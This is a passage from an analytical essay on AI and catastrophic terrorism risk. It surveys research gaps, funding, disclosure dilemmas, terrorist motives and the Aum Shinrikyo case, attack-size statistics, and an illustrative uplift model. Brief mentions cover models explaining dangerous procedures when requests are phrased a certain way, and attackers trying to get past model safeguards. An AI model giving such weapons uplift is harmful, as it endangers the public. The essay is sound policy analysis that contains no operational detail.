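The counts in the second and third rows both include the same three conferences, yet one has five times as many papers on dangerous abilities. Part of the gap may come from the extra years, and part from different rules for which papers to include, since Silva dropped those in which safety was only a side issue. Both figures are tiny, though neither is reliable to within a few papers. Silva's 12 are about one in every 5,800 papers.

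Counting only those 12 papers is too strict. Silva also found 422 papers on red-teaming (in which testers try to make a model misbehave), 127 on making models withstand attack and 124 on safeguards. Much of this work helps to stop malicious users even if the researchers never mention terrorists or criminals. The conferences Silva studied published between 12 and almost 700 papers on malicious use, or about 0.02 to 1 per cent of the total, depending on how much of this work we count.

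None of these three conference counts covers the main computer-security conferences or the terrorism journals, where one would expect to find studies of AI-written malware or extremist propaganda. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also excludes workshop papers, reports and blog posts, which it describes as a large part of safety work.

Some other harms from AI have been studied even less than malicious use. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only 10 papers in 2025 on threats to people's thinking and mental health, such as addiction to chatbots. Silva, who argues that the safety field ignores racism, found no safety paper whose abstract named Black communities. People who study these harms often complain that companies and governments give too much attention to catastrophic misuse. The complaints can all be true, because most AI researchers work on none of these subjects.

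### Money, missing cases and closed records

Of the proposed causes, funding is supported by the most data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, about 14 times what American public bodies spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024. The grants listed in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the main philanthropic funders, total roughly $550 million for 2025, including some double counting. That is less than a five-hundredth of US private investment in AI, and it covers all of AI safety, with only part going to work on misuse.

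These sums show that money goes to applications of AI, but much of it pays for computers and products rather than studies of AI's benefits. Public spending is also hard to sort into benefits and harms because so much of it is military. According to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, the Defense Department accounts for 98.9 per cent of the potential value of American federal AI contracts.

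Companies' incentives could explain which kinds of safety research they prefer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) categorised 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. The largest group, 39 per cent, was about learning from human feedback, which makes a model more useful to customers as well as safer. Another 11 per cent were about testing for dangerous abilities, and 3 per cent were about unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

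But companies also have a strong commercial reason to prevent misuse, because an attack planned with their model would badly damage their reputation. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared the publications of five AI companies and six American universities. They criticized companies for writing almost exclusively about malicious use when disclosing risks, and for ignoring the harm that ordinary commercial use can do. Commercial incentives may therefore explain why researchers study AI's applications more than its dangers, but they are a much less convincing explanation for why researchers would study malicious use less than other dangers.

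Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest further reasons why researchers choose the safety topics they do, including regulation, the appeal of problems that yield quick results, and companies' influence on universities. These suggestions are sensible but conjectural, and they say the list rests largely on their own perception.

A shortage of cases is a better explanation for the gap in terrorism research. Wells knew of few examples when he wrote. He cited a November 2023 report by Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative backed by a UN counter-terrorism body, which described terrorists' use of generative AI as "in its experimental phase". Scholars who study past attacks therefore had little to work with. This explanation doesn't apply to crime, since De Meo wrote in 2021 that AI already had a "proven track record" in cybercrime. A lack of cases also doesn't prevent anyone from testing a model. The shortage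 may even mean that the small literature on terrorists' use of AI was about the right size for the problem at the time.

Cases may also look rare because outsiders can't see them. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the logs of how people use their models and the internal reports of what went wrong. Anthropic, for example, has a tool, Clio, for studying conversations without exposing users' identities, but it covered only users of the company's own app, not business customers. Police and intelligence services hold other evidence. In October 2023 Christopher Wray, then FBI director, said that terrorists had used AI to spread propaganda and had tried to get past models' safeguards. Scholars can quote such a statement, as Wells does, but can't count or classify the cases behind it.

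AI companies have recently become more secretive. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academics report AI's abilities, cites a fall from 58 to 40 in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose. This secrecy has plausibly reduced research into misuse, but the effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the studies that scholars would have written with better access.

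### The danger of publishing what researchers find

Successful research on malicious use can help attackers, which is seldom true of research on benefits. Suppose a researcher discovers that a hosted model will explain a dangerous procedure if users phrase the request in a certain way. If she publishes the details at once, attackers can use them, but if she keeps quiet, the gap stays open and someone else may find it. The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the developer first and publish after the repair. This works much less well for an open-weight model, because copies that people already have stay unrepaired.

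Some findings would help an attacker even if the researcher left out every technical detail. An attacker who read that most beginners fail at a particular stage of making a weapon, and that AI helps them through it, would know what to ask an AI about. The researcher could show the full results only to governments and developers, but then other scientists could not check her work, and the public would have to trust her conclusions, whether alarming or reassuring.

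Delaney and colleagues found that the risk of publishing varies with the subject. Research into how a model represents ideas internally is fairly safe to publish, but some research on resisting attacks could teach adversaries how to defeat the defences. Delaney and colleagues add that a company may leave research unpublished because it wants to keep the results from competitors or is reluctant to write a paper. An outsider who finds no paper can't tell which of these reasons applied, or whether the company did the research at all.

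Designers of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, have had to make a similar compromise. The WMDP benchmark, released in 2024, measures knowledge that could contribute to biological, chemical and computer attacks. Its multiple-choice questions test related knowledge instead of the most dangerous facts, and the designers removed sensitive material before publishing the test. Anyone can therefore use it, but a high score is only indirect evidence that a model could help with a weapon.

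It is unclear how much research has gone unpublished because of these worries. Researchers still publish attacks on AI models, which appear in about a fifth of the safety papers in Silva's count. Secrecy probably matters most for biological and chemical weapons. The same count includes only one paper on biological risk, which is consistent with this, but biosecurity specialists may publish elsewhere.

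### Do terrorism scholars and AI researchers work apart?

The two groups mostly publish in different places and use different methods. Silva found that 97 per cent of safety papers appeared at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and that only about 1 per cent studied people. Scholars of terrorism have also noticed this gap. *Developing CTS 4-o* (Martini, 2025) urges scholars in critical terrorism studies, which questions how states define and fight terrorism, to engage more thoroughly with AI.

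This shows that the fields are separate, but not that their separation caused the neglect. There are also exceptions, such as the 2017 Oxford workshop that brought counter-terrorism specialists and AI researchers together, and some terrorism scholars now test chatbots themselves. The separation may have harmed the quality of the research more than its quantity. An AI researcher can establish that a model answers a dangerous question without knowing whether any terrorist group would want the answer, and a terrorism scholar may know what the group wants but misjudge what the model can do.

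### Is malicious use still neglected in 2026?

AI safety research has grown quickly since 2023, from 160 papers that year to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, by Silva's count. Funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expect to give a total of about $1.8 billion in 2026, more than three times the 2025 total. Most of this is for AI safety in general, but Macroscopic lists preventing misuse as a priority, and the OpenAI Foundation lists biosecurity and cybersecurity.

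The kind of research has changed as well. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024), a note for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, divides the literature on terrorists and AI into two types. In the older, theoretical type, researchers try to anticipate what terrorists might do. In the newer type, they try to get AI tools to produce harmful material under controlled conditions. Examples in the note include tests that the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, published in May 2024.

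Developers also publish more about misuse than they used to. Chalkidis and Søgaard read the technical documents that seven American and Chinese developers released with their models between 2022 and 2025, and found that coverage of cyberattacks and CBRN weapons had increased in the last two years. Some companies now describe actual misuse. In one report, discussed by Strauss and colleagues, Anthropic described customers who had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake political accounts. These reports give outsiders evidence they could not have collected themselves, although the companies choose which cases to include.

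The field as a whole is therefore no longer "in its infancy". Malicious use still gets less attention than AI's benefits, in the sense that far more people build and apply AI than study its misuse. But the same is true of most technologies. Far more engineers design cars than study how criminals use them, and few people consider that a problem. A more useful test is whether researchers can answer the questions that decisions about safeguards and policing depend on, and they still have little evidence on several of them.

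Researchers know least about what malicious people do with AI. Nearly 94 per cent of the safety papers in Silva's count relied on automated measurements, and fewer than 1 per cent drew on systems in real use. A test can show that a model answers a question about explosives correctly, but not whether a militant would think of asking it, trust the answer or be able to act on it. Researchers could learn more from interviews, court records and seized devices, but such work is slow and sometimes dangerous, and few besides Juelich have done fieldwork with militants.

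Academic studies also age quickly. *Frontier Lag* raises the question of whether a published result for an old model such as GPT-3.5 is evidence of what AI can do now. Sceptics who cite a model's failure to help with an attack in 2023 have poor evidence about models in 2026. Pessimists also have poor evidence if they cite a model that passed a test by repeating textbook facts, because passing that way never showed that the model could give practical help.

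Conventional attacks are another gap in the research. UNICRI and UNCCT note that terrorists have tended to use simple weapons such as firearms, blades and vehicles. Yet as Silva observes, the safety policies of leading developers concentrate on CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The companies have a good reason for this focus, since an epidemic can kill millions of people, far more than a shooting can. But it gives them less reason to measure how much a model helps someone choose a target or plan a shooting, even though terrorists attempt such attacks far more often. These studies would also help people who care only about catastrophes. Mass biological attacks are too rare for anyone to check a laboratory estimate of uplift against the record, but shootings and bombings are common enough that researchers could compare their tests' predictions with what attackers later did.

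## Would any terrorist want a global catastrophe, and has any come close?

Most terrorist groups want something that a global catastrophe would destroy. Torres (2016), a philosopher who writes on existential risk, gave the example of the Irish Republican Army, which could not have won Northern Ireland by bringing down society everywhere. Groups also depend on supporters for money, recruits and shelter, and a pandemic or nuclear war would kill many of those supporters. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* points out that most groups have little reason even to experiment with exotic weapons, since guns and bombs usually serve their purpose and a failed experiment can drive supporters away.

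These reasons apply more strongly to human extinction than to a global catastrophe that most people would survive. A group that hated one country might accept 10 million deaths there if it expected its own people to escape. It is hard to say how many groups think this way, partly because, as Jeffrey Bale complained, research on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction has focused far more on materials and technical skills than on motives.

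### Who might want one

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), which Ackerman called largely a thought experiment, asks whether terrorists could destroy humanity or cause civilisation to collapse worldwide. It counts any extremist violence by a non-state group or individual as terrorism, even if the attackers are not trying to intimidate anyone. A definition that required intimidation would exclude an attack that killed everybody, since there would be no one left to intimidate. The article first describes existential terrorists as people who aim at extinction or collapse, but then widens the term to include those who might cause either unintentionally.

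They think that among the roughly eight billion people alive, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate the rest. But one person would find this much harder to do than a group would, and the members of a group usually have to agree on the goal. People join violent groups for many reasons, including family loyalty, romance and thrill-seeking, but few of those reasons would lead them to accept the end of the world. A group would need a shared ideology to agree on that goal, and few ideologies support it. The argument is sensible, though it gets weaker if technology lets one person do the work of several.

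Kallenborn and Ackerman find three ideologies that might support a global catastrophe. In the first, which they call cathartic utopianism, believers think a corrupt world must be destroyed so that a better one can replace it. Most of them are content to leave the destruction to God or fate, and only those who think they must cause it themselves are dangerous. The article's examples include the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the American group Heaven's Gate. Heaven's Gate is a weak example because its members killed only themselves.

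The second ideology is an extreme environmentalism whose adherents want humans, or at least their civilisation, gone so that other species can flourish. In 1989 a contributor to the *Earth First! Journal* appealed for research on a virus that would kill only humans. A Chicago group called RISE had already gone further in the 1970s. According to *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the article that the Irregular Warfare Initiative published, RISE wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally conscious revolutionaries. This goal limited its methods, since the band would have needed a habitable planet.

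The third is strong negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering and not about increasing happiness. Taken literally, it could justify ending all human life, because the dead don't suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this objection in 1958. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the view.

Since 2025 the FBI has used another category, "nihilistic violent extremists". It defines them as people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hatred of society and a desire to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Just Security reported that in one of the first cases, investigators found that the accused was affiliated with the Order of the Nine Angles, a movement that mixes occultism with Nazi ideas.

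The label "nihilistic violent extremism" covers many people who don't want a global catastrophe, although it sounds like a description of those who do. Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, argues that it lumps together people who have little in common except the websites they use. Members of 764, the network to which American authorities most often apply the label, mainly extort minors online, and they seem to want sexual gratification and status among themselves. No Lives Matter and Maniacs Murder Cult do want society to collapse, but as a step towards white supremacy. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, several news outlets linked the attackers to nihilistic extremism, but their purported 75-page manifesto mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight. Another article in Just Security also calls the official definition too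 broad, and says it misses much of the violence it is meant to describe.

The number of cases under this label is therefore poor evidence of how many people want a catastrophe. But even after Clifford's correction, the neo-Nazi groups might still want one. Someone who wants civilisation to fall so that a white-supremacist order can follow still wants it to fall, much as RISE did. These groups appear to lack the means, though, and the San Diego attackers used guns.

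### Attacking, spoiling and provoking

Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists could cause extinction or collapse. The first is an existential attack, which can be direct or indirect. For a direct attack, the only existing weapons they consider even plausible are biological, mainly engineered microbes, because a contagious disease spreads without further help from the attackers. Such a disease would still have to overcome quarantines, vaccines, and natural limits on how deadly and contagious it can be. They also consider artificial superintelligence and self-replicating nanorobots, but neither existed when they wrote, so they put the immediate risk from both at zero.

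In an indirect attack, terrorists would provoke states into using their own weapons. A group that stole or built a nuclear bomb could devastate a city, but it could not plausibly get enough bombs to threaten humanity. To do that, it would have to start a war between nuclear powers, for instance by making one believe that the other had attacked. Political leaders would have to react as the group intended, probably in the middle of a crisis.

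The second route is a spoiler, an attack that stops others from preventing a catastrophe. If a large asteroid were heading for Earth, a saboteur could doom humanity by delaying the mission to deflect it. This might take only ordinary explosives. But it would work only if an asteroid were already on its way and there were no time to launch a second mission. Terrorists who broke up a climate summit would achieve much less, since governments could meet again a few weeks later.

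The third route, systemic harm, can lead to a catastrophe even if the attackers do not want one. For example, if a group killed many people with an engineered microbe, frightened governments might restrict biological research so tightly that scientists could not respond to a worse natural pandemic. Governments could also spend so much on fighting terrorism that they neglected other dangers, or hurriedly remove the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt down the attackers.

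| Route | Must the attackers want a catastrophe? | Ability needed | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential attack | Yes | Extraordinary | For an indirect attack, states must respond with their own weapons |
| Spoiler | Not always | Often modest | Another catastrophe must already be close, with no time to repair the damage |
| Systemic harm | No | Anything from low to high | Governments must neglect or worsen another danger |

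Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm is "extremely low, at least in the near to medium term", though not zero. They call their assessment preliminary and give no probability. Ackerman told Stone that he would not lose sleep over the risk, and that spoilers, which sabotage defenses against a catastrophe, were "much more plausible" than direct attacks. Spoilers are easier to carry out, but they are not necessarily more likely to end in catastrophe, because they also require a separate threat, such as an asteroid.

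Their conclusion also applies only to extinction and the collapse of civilisation. A disease that killed one person in 800 would be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Ćirković's figures, and it could kill that many without reaching remote populations or defeating every countermeasure. Kallenborn and Ackerman have little doubt that terrorists armed with biological weapons could kill on a large scale. So the chance of a global catastrophe must be higher than the chance of extinction, but their article does not show how much higher. The history of groups that have tried to kill very large numbers of people is more useful for estimating that chance, and the best-documented case is Aum Shinrikyo.

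### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara prophesied in 1985 that an apocalypse was coming and that he and his followers could help to avert it. He later taught that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The turning point appears to have been the parliamentary election of 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. Its members had already begun killing in 1989, when they murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who opposed the cult, along with his wife and baby son.

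Accounts of Asahara's goal differ. Kallenborn and Ackerman's shorter article says he wanted a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* describes a plot to hasten Armageddon and overthrow the Japanese government. In both accounts he expected to survive and be in charge afterwards, so he probably wanted a catastrophe but not extinction.

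Few terrorist groups have had as many resources as the cult. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more abroad, mostly in Russia. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) put the worldwide total at 40,000 to 60,000 and the cult's assets at more than $1 billion, though it was written before most of the trials had finished. Asahara recruited scientists and doctors from leading universities. The cult also bought a military helicopter, land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium, and equipment for making rifles. Some members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for plans for an earthquake machine.

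Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. The cult worked seriously on two agents, botulinum toxin and the bacterium that causes anthrax. In 1990 members sprayed large amounts of liquid from trucks near targets that included two American naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament, although it had not harmed the mice they tested it on. Nobody fell ill, not even the members who accidentally exposed themselves. Later attacks with anthrax bacteria also harmed no people, as far as anyone knows. Bleek thinks the programme most likely failed because the cult never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism.

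The head of the programme had done doctoral research in virology and another senior member was a physician, so lack of education was not the main problem. But neither had much practice with bacteria. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch of the first edition of his report that such work takes a "hands-on feel". This is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. Danzig thought that trained chemists could rely more on instructions.

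The cult's chemists did make the nerve agent sarin. In June 1994 members released it in a residential area of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140. On 20 March 1995 five members released it on Tokyo subway trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died at the time, and a fourteenth died in 2020 after years of severe illness. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives more than 5,800 injured, the number of victims who received payments under a Japanese relief law, while ABC News gives more than 6,000. Police raided the cult's headquarters two days after the attack, and Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018.

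In all, Aum killed 27 people. It would have had to kill about 370,000 times as many to reach 10 million.

### Why both sides cite Aum

*CBRN Annotated Bib* notes that both people who fear CBRN terrorism and people who discount it cite Aum. Those who fear it emphasize that Aum was rich, determined and wanted to kill on a huge scale, and that the authorities failed to stop it in time. The Senate staff called the case a "harsh wake-up call", and an American law-enforcement official admitted to them that the cult had not been "on our radar screen". According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several public figures and political scientists then predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a CBRN weapon within five or ten years. When the review appeared about 25 years later, no attack on the scale they feared had happened.

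Sceptics emphasise that Aum's biological weapons programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff, and *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) examines why. If a group with scientists, laboratories and years to experiment could not make one person ill with a biological weapon, a handful of militants in a rented flat should have even less chance. Asahara himself seems to have decided that American officials had exaggerated the threat of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

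According to Bleek, Aum faced several obstacles, and if its scientists had overcome one, the next would probably have stopped them. But he blames the failure as much on bungling as on the difficulty of the task. The cult produced material in bulk without evidence that it worked, and its leaders moved quickly from one weapon to another. A more patient group might make fewer mistakes. Repeated failure did not discourage Aum, so a government that learns of a clumsy attempt should not assume the group will give up.

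Aum was one unusual cult, so its failure cannot settle the argument, but it does show that money and university degrees are not enough to succeed, as many people in 1995 assumed they were. It is much weaker evidence of how a competent group would fare, because Aum wasn't one. The disagreement is largely about what the cult lacked. If it mainly lacked patience and sense, other groups could have had both at any time since, yet none is known to have built a working biological weapon for mass killing. If it mainly lacked practical skill, its failure is reassuring only as long as that skill remains hard to get.

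### What the sizes of past attacks suggest

Another approach is to ignore motives and look at the statistics of past attacks. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) analysed a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were an outlier or were to be expected given the rest of the record.

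The answer depends on the fact that attack sizes have a "heavy tail". Most deadly attacks kill fewer than ten people, but very large ones are much more common than a typical attack would suggest. Human height does not behave like this. The tallest person in a city may be a third taller than average but is never six times as tall as the second tallest. The attacks of 11 September, by contrast, killed nearly six times as many people as the next largest in the database, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 that killed about 500. (Those bombings, carried out with ordinary explosives, killed about 35 times as many people as Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway.)

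A power law is one kind of heavy tail. In the power law that Clauset and Woodard fitted to attacks with at least ten deaths, the share of attacks that kill *x* people or more is proportional to *x* to the power of −1.4. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are therefore about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. If deaths per attack followed a bell curve, as height does, the chance would fall so fast that nobody would ever expect to see an attack of that size.

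Clauset and Woodard's estimates suggest that an attack as deadly as 11 September was not a fluke. They removed 11 September from the data, drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks and fitted a power law to the tail of each. From each curve they calculated the chance that at least one attack in the 40 years covered by the data would kill 2,749 people or more, the figure they used for the deaths in New York. The average was about 30 per cent. It rose to 35 per cent when they estimated from the data where the tail began, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 18 to 67 per cent. Two other types of curve fitted the data about as well as the power law and gave 19 and 11 per cent.

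They also forecast the chance of at least one more attack on the scale of 11 September between 2012 and 2021. It was 19 to 46 per cent if the number of deadly attacks stayed at about 2,000 a year, and 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400 a year. In this model the number of large attacks depends on the total number of attacks, so ordinary policing that prevents small attacks also makes a huge one less likely.

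Statisticians questioned several of the assumptions. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, reports that they disagreed about how to model extreme events and whether attacks can be treated as independent draws from the same distribution. A published reply, *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), raised the problem of predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard accept much of this, writing that it would be foolish to believe the assumption holds strictly over very long periods, since technology and politics change. But they think it is good enough for worldwide estimates over a few decades.

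The statistical fit to past terrorist attacks is not good enough for estimating the chance of a global catastrophe. Ten million deaths is more than 3,600 times the toll of the largest attack in the data, and at that distance small differences between curves produce very different estimates. If the main power law held that far and there were 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of an attack killing 10 million people would be roughly one in 150,000 per decade. But Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate curve to international attacks, which made up 12 per cent of the total and had a heavier tail. Extending that curve, with international attacks still at 12 per cent of the total, gives roughly one in 2,000. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 75, and nothing in the database can show which is closer to the truth.

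The bigger problem is that an attack with millions of victims would have to kill in a different way. A bomb kills the people near it, and no truck could carry enough explosive to kill 10 million, whereas a contagious disease can keep killing long after the attacker is dead. Records of conventional attacks are therefore a poor guide to how many people such a weapon would kill. The curve could be far too high, because conventional attacks may have a natural limit well below a million deaths, or far too low, if some group acquires a weapon that spreads by itself. Clauset and Woodard themselves say that researchers lack tested models of what causes the largest attacks, and that this is a particular problem for CBRN weapons.

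Clauset and Woodard suggest that large and small attacks may come from much the same social and political processes, while Kallenborn and Ackerman think that existential terrorism takes quite different motives and abilities from the usual kind. Both can be right, because they are writing about different scales of attack. The hijackers of 2001 killed thousands by combining familiar methods, whereas a group that wanted to kill millions would need a weapon that no terrorist has yet used successfully. The database can't show how close anyone has come to having one, because it includes only attacks that killed somebody. It therefore omits Aum's years of work on biological weapons.

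## How would AI make terrorism a catastrophic risk?

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a wish to kill on a huge scale, but it could not make a working biological weapon. People who fear AI-assisted terrorism think AI could supply what such groups have lacked. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death.
2. Lack of ability has held them back.
3. AI supplies that ability cheaply to many people.
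4. Defences do not keep pace.
5. One success may be enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Different authors supply different parts of the argument. Brundage and colleagues explain how AI could spread the ability to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a single attacker may be enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that defenders will fall behind. The conclusion needs all five premises. For example, if terrorists have mostly avoided exotic weapons because guns and bombs serve them well, making exotic weapons easier to build would change much less.

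### How AI could spread the ability to attack

Brundage and colleagues expect AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of attacks. Existing threats would expand mainly because AI systems can be efficient and scalable. A system is *efficient* if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could, and *scalable* if more computing power or more copies let it do the task many more times. Face recognition is both, since a program that works on one camera can monitor many others for much less than analysts' wages.

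Because AI systems are efficient and scalable, they let more people carry out attacks and let each attacker do so more often. Targets that were once not worth the effort may then become worth attacking. In spear phishing, for example, a fraudster studies a victim and writes a message that seems to come from a friend or colleague. This takes skilled labour, so fraudsters have had to choose between sending a few convincing messages and many crude ones. AI makes that choice less necessary. AI also spreads quickly, because software is easier to get than hardware and researchers often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks.

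AI could also make people more willing to attack. Someone who expects to stay anonymous and never see the victims has less to fear and may feel less guilt. Brundage and colleagues point out that military drone operators, who have to watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. Distance would make little difference to someone who already wants to kill millions, but it might make accomplices easier to recruit.

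Some attacks would be new because people could not carry them out without AI, such as one that requires choosing the flight path of every drone in a large swarm. Other attacks would be new because the victims rely on AI. If one system controls many robots or vehicles, a single attack on it could make them all fail at once.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that attacks will become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Not all of these changes affect the risk of global catastrophe. More spear phishing only means more fraud, and finer targeting helps an assassin more than it helps someone who wants to kill indiscriminately. The most important changes for catastrophic risk are the larger number of capable attackers, the chance of many systems failing at once, and the difficulty of working out who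 was responsible.

### Do defences keep pace?

Brundage and colleagues forecast that these changes would follow "absent the development of adequate defenses". They analysed the long-term balance between attackers and defenders but did not claim to have settled it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

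For infrastructure, the main problem is "patch lag", the time between discovering a software flaw and fixing it on the machines that run the software. A water company may be unable to stop its equipment to install an update, or the firm that wrote the software may have gone out of business, so some flaws stay open for years or even decades. AI can help engineers find flaws and write fixes, but it does not get the fixes installed. Frequently updated software, such as the Chrome web browser, is more resilient. The premise that defences do not keep pace is therefore much stronger for an old control system than for an up-to-date laptop.

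For biology, the paper argues that developing a cure takes longer than releasing a disease, and that the disease spreads in the meantime. It compares this with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s American programme to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles, which never produced an impermeable shield. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a missile shield has to stop nearly every missile, since each one that gets through can destroy a city. Public health measures can work while being much less thorough, because an epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would otherwise infect three people, preventing a little over two-thirds of those infections is enough. This does not require a cure, though it is still very hard to do quickly, as COVID-19 showed.

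### A calculation with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. All its numbers are invented, so it can't be used to estimate the real risk.

Suppose that 100 people or groups are willing to cause a global catastrophe, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being capable of it, and that a capable one has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding in any given year. There is then roughly a one-in-ten chance that any capable attacker exists. The yearly risk is 100 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.1 per cent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years is 0.999^20, or about 98 per cent, so the risk over 20 years is about 2 per cent.

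Now suppose that AI makes one of the 100 willing attackers capable and changes nothing else. The risk rises to about 1 per cent a year, or 18 per cent over 20 years. To bring it back down, defenders would have to cut a capable attacker's yearly chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the number of willing attackers. If there were ten instead of 100, the risk with AI's help would be 0.1 per cent a year, the same as the risk from 100 attackers without AI. The record of terrorist motives is too thin to say with confidence whether ten or 100 is closer to the truth.

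Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They say the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of such people, and conclude that the risk would grow by orders of magnitude if AI gave the skill to orders of magnitude more people.

This holds only if the newly capable people are as dangerous, on average, as the existing experts. The newcomers might be more likely to attack, because experts have careers to lose and colleagues who may notice something odd. They might also be less likely to succeed, because they would depend on AI for things that experts have practised for years.

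No expert is known to have deliberately started a pandemic, but this record among a small group can't show that it would be safe for a much larger group to have the same ability. Suppose 30,000 people had the ability for ten years, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of attacking in a given year. There would be about a 74 per cent chance of seeing no attack in that time. If three million people had the same ability and inclination, there would be about three attacks a year.

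Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". They think this habit worsens a more basic difficulty: analysts cannot list all the catastrophes they would need to assign probabilities to. They propose writing and refining detailed scenarios, then estimating each one's likelihood and cost, much as an insurance underwriter would. This could reveal dangers that a calculation like the one above leaves out, though the probabilities would still rest on judgement.

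*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parameters and judges, in words rather than figures, how AI is likely to shift each one. Such judgements are harder to check than numbers, but they avoid false precision. The paper concludes that more wars outside the great powers would probably increase the expected harm, mainly because AI capabilities would spread to armed groups and help them plan. It treats help with coordination as much less certain. It also warns that the true effect could be lower or significantly higher than its assessment, especially for biological attacks.

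### Information, skill and materials

To be capable, an attacker needs information about what to do, the practical skill to do it, and the materials and equipment. AI might help a great deal with one of these and hardly at all with another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of the willing attackers can find the information, 2.5 per cent have the skill and 5 per cent can get the materials. Multiplying the three gives the 0.1 per cent who were capable in the first version of the calculation.

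| What AI changes | Information | Skill | Materials | Capable | Risk per year | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Everyone has the information | 100% | 2.5% | 5% | 0.125% | 0.125% | 2.5% |
| Ten times as many have the skill | 80% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 18% |
| Both | 100% | 25% | 5% | 1.25% | 1.25% | 22% |

Removing the information barrier completely raises the yearly risk by only a quarter, because most of the attackers could already get past it. Increasing the share who have the skill to only a quarter raises the risk tenfold. A chatbot that recites textbook facts may therefore add little risk, while one that can work out why an experiment failed could add a lot. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites a warning about this kind of practical help from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.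 Experiments are needed to find out whether AI can pass on practical skill.

Even if AI gave every willing attacker both the information and the skill, only 5 per cent would be capable in this example, because the rest could not get the materials. Halving that 5 per cent would halve the risk in every row of the table, so controls on materials are useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. But materials may be getting easier to obtain for reasons unrelated to chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the cost of gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order, has halved about every 15 months. At that rate it would fall by a factor of about 250 in ten years.

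Multiplying the three shares also assumes they are unrelated, which they probably aren't. A trained microbiologist is far more likely than other people to have a laboratory. If AI taught the skill mostly to people without a laboratory, it would add less risk than the table suggests.

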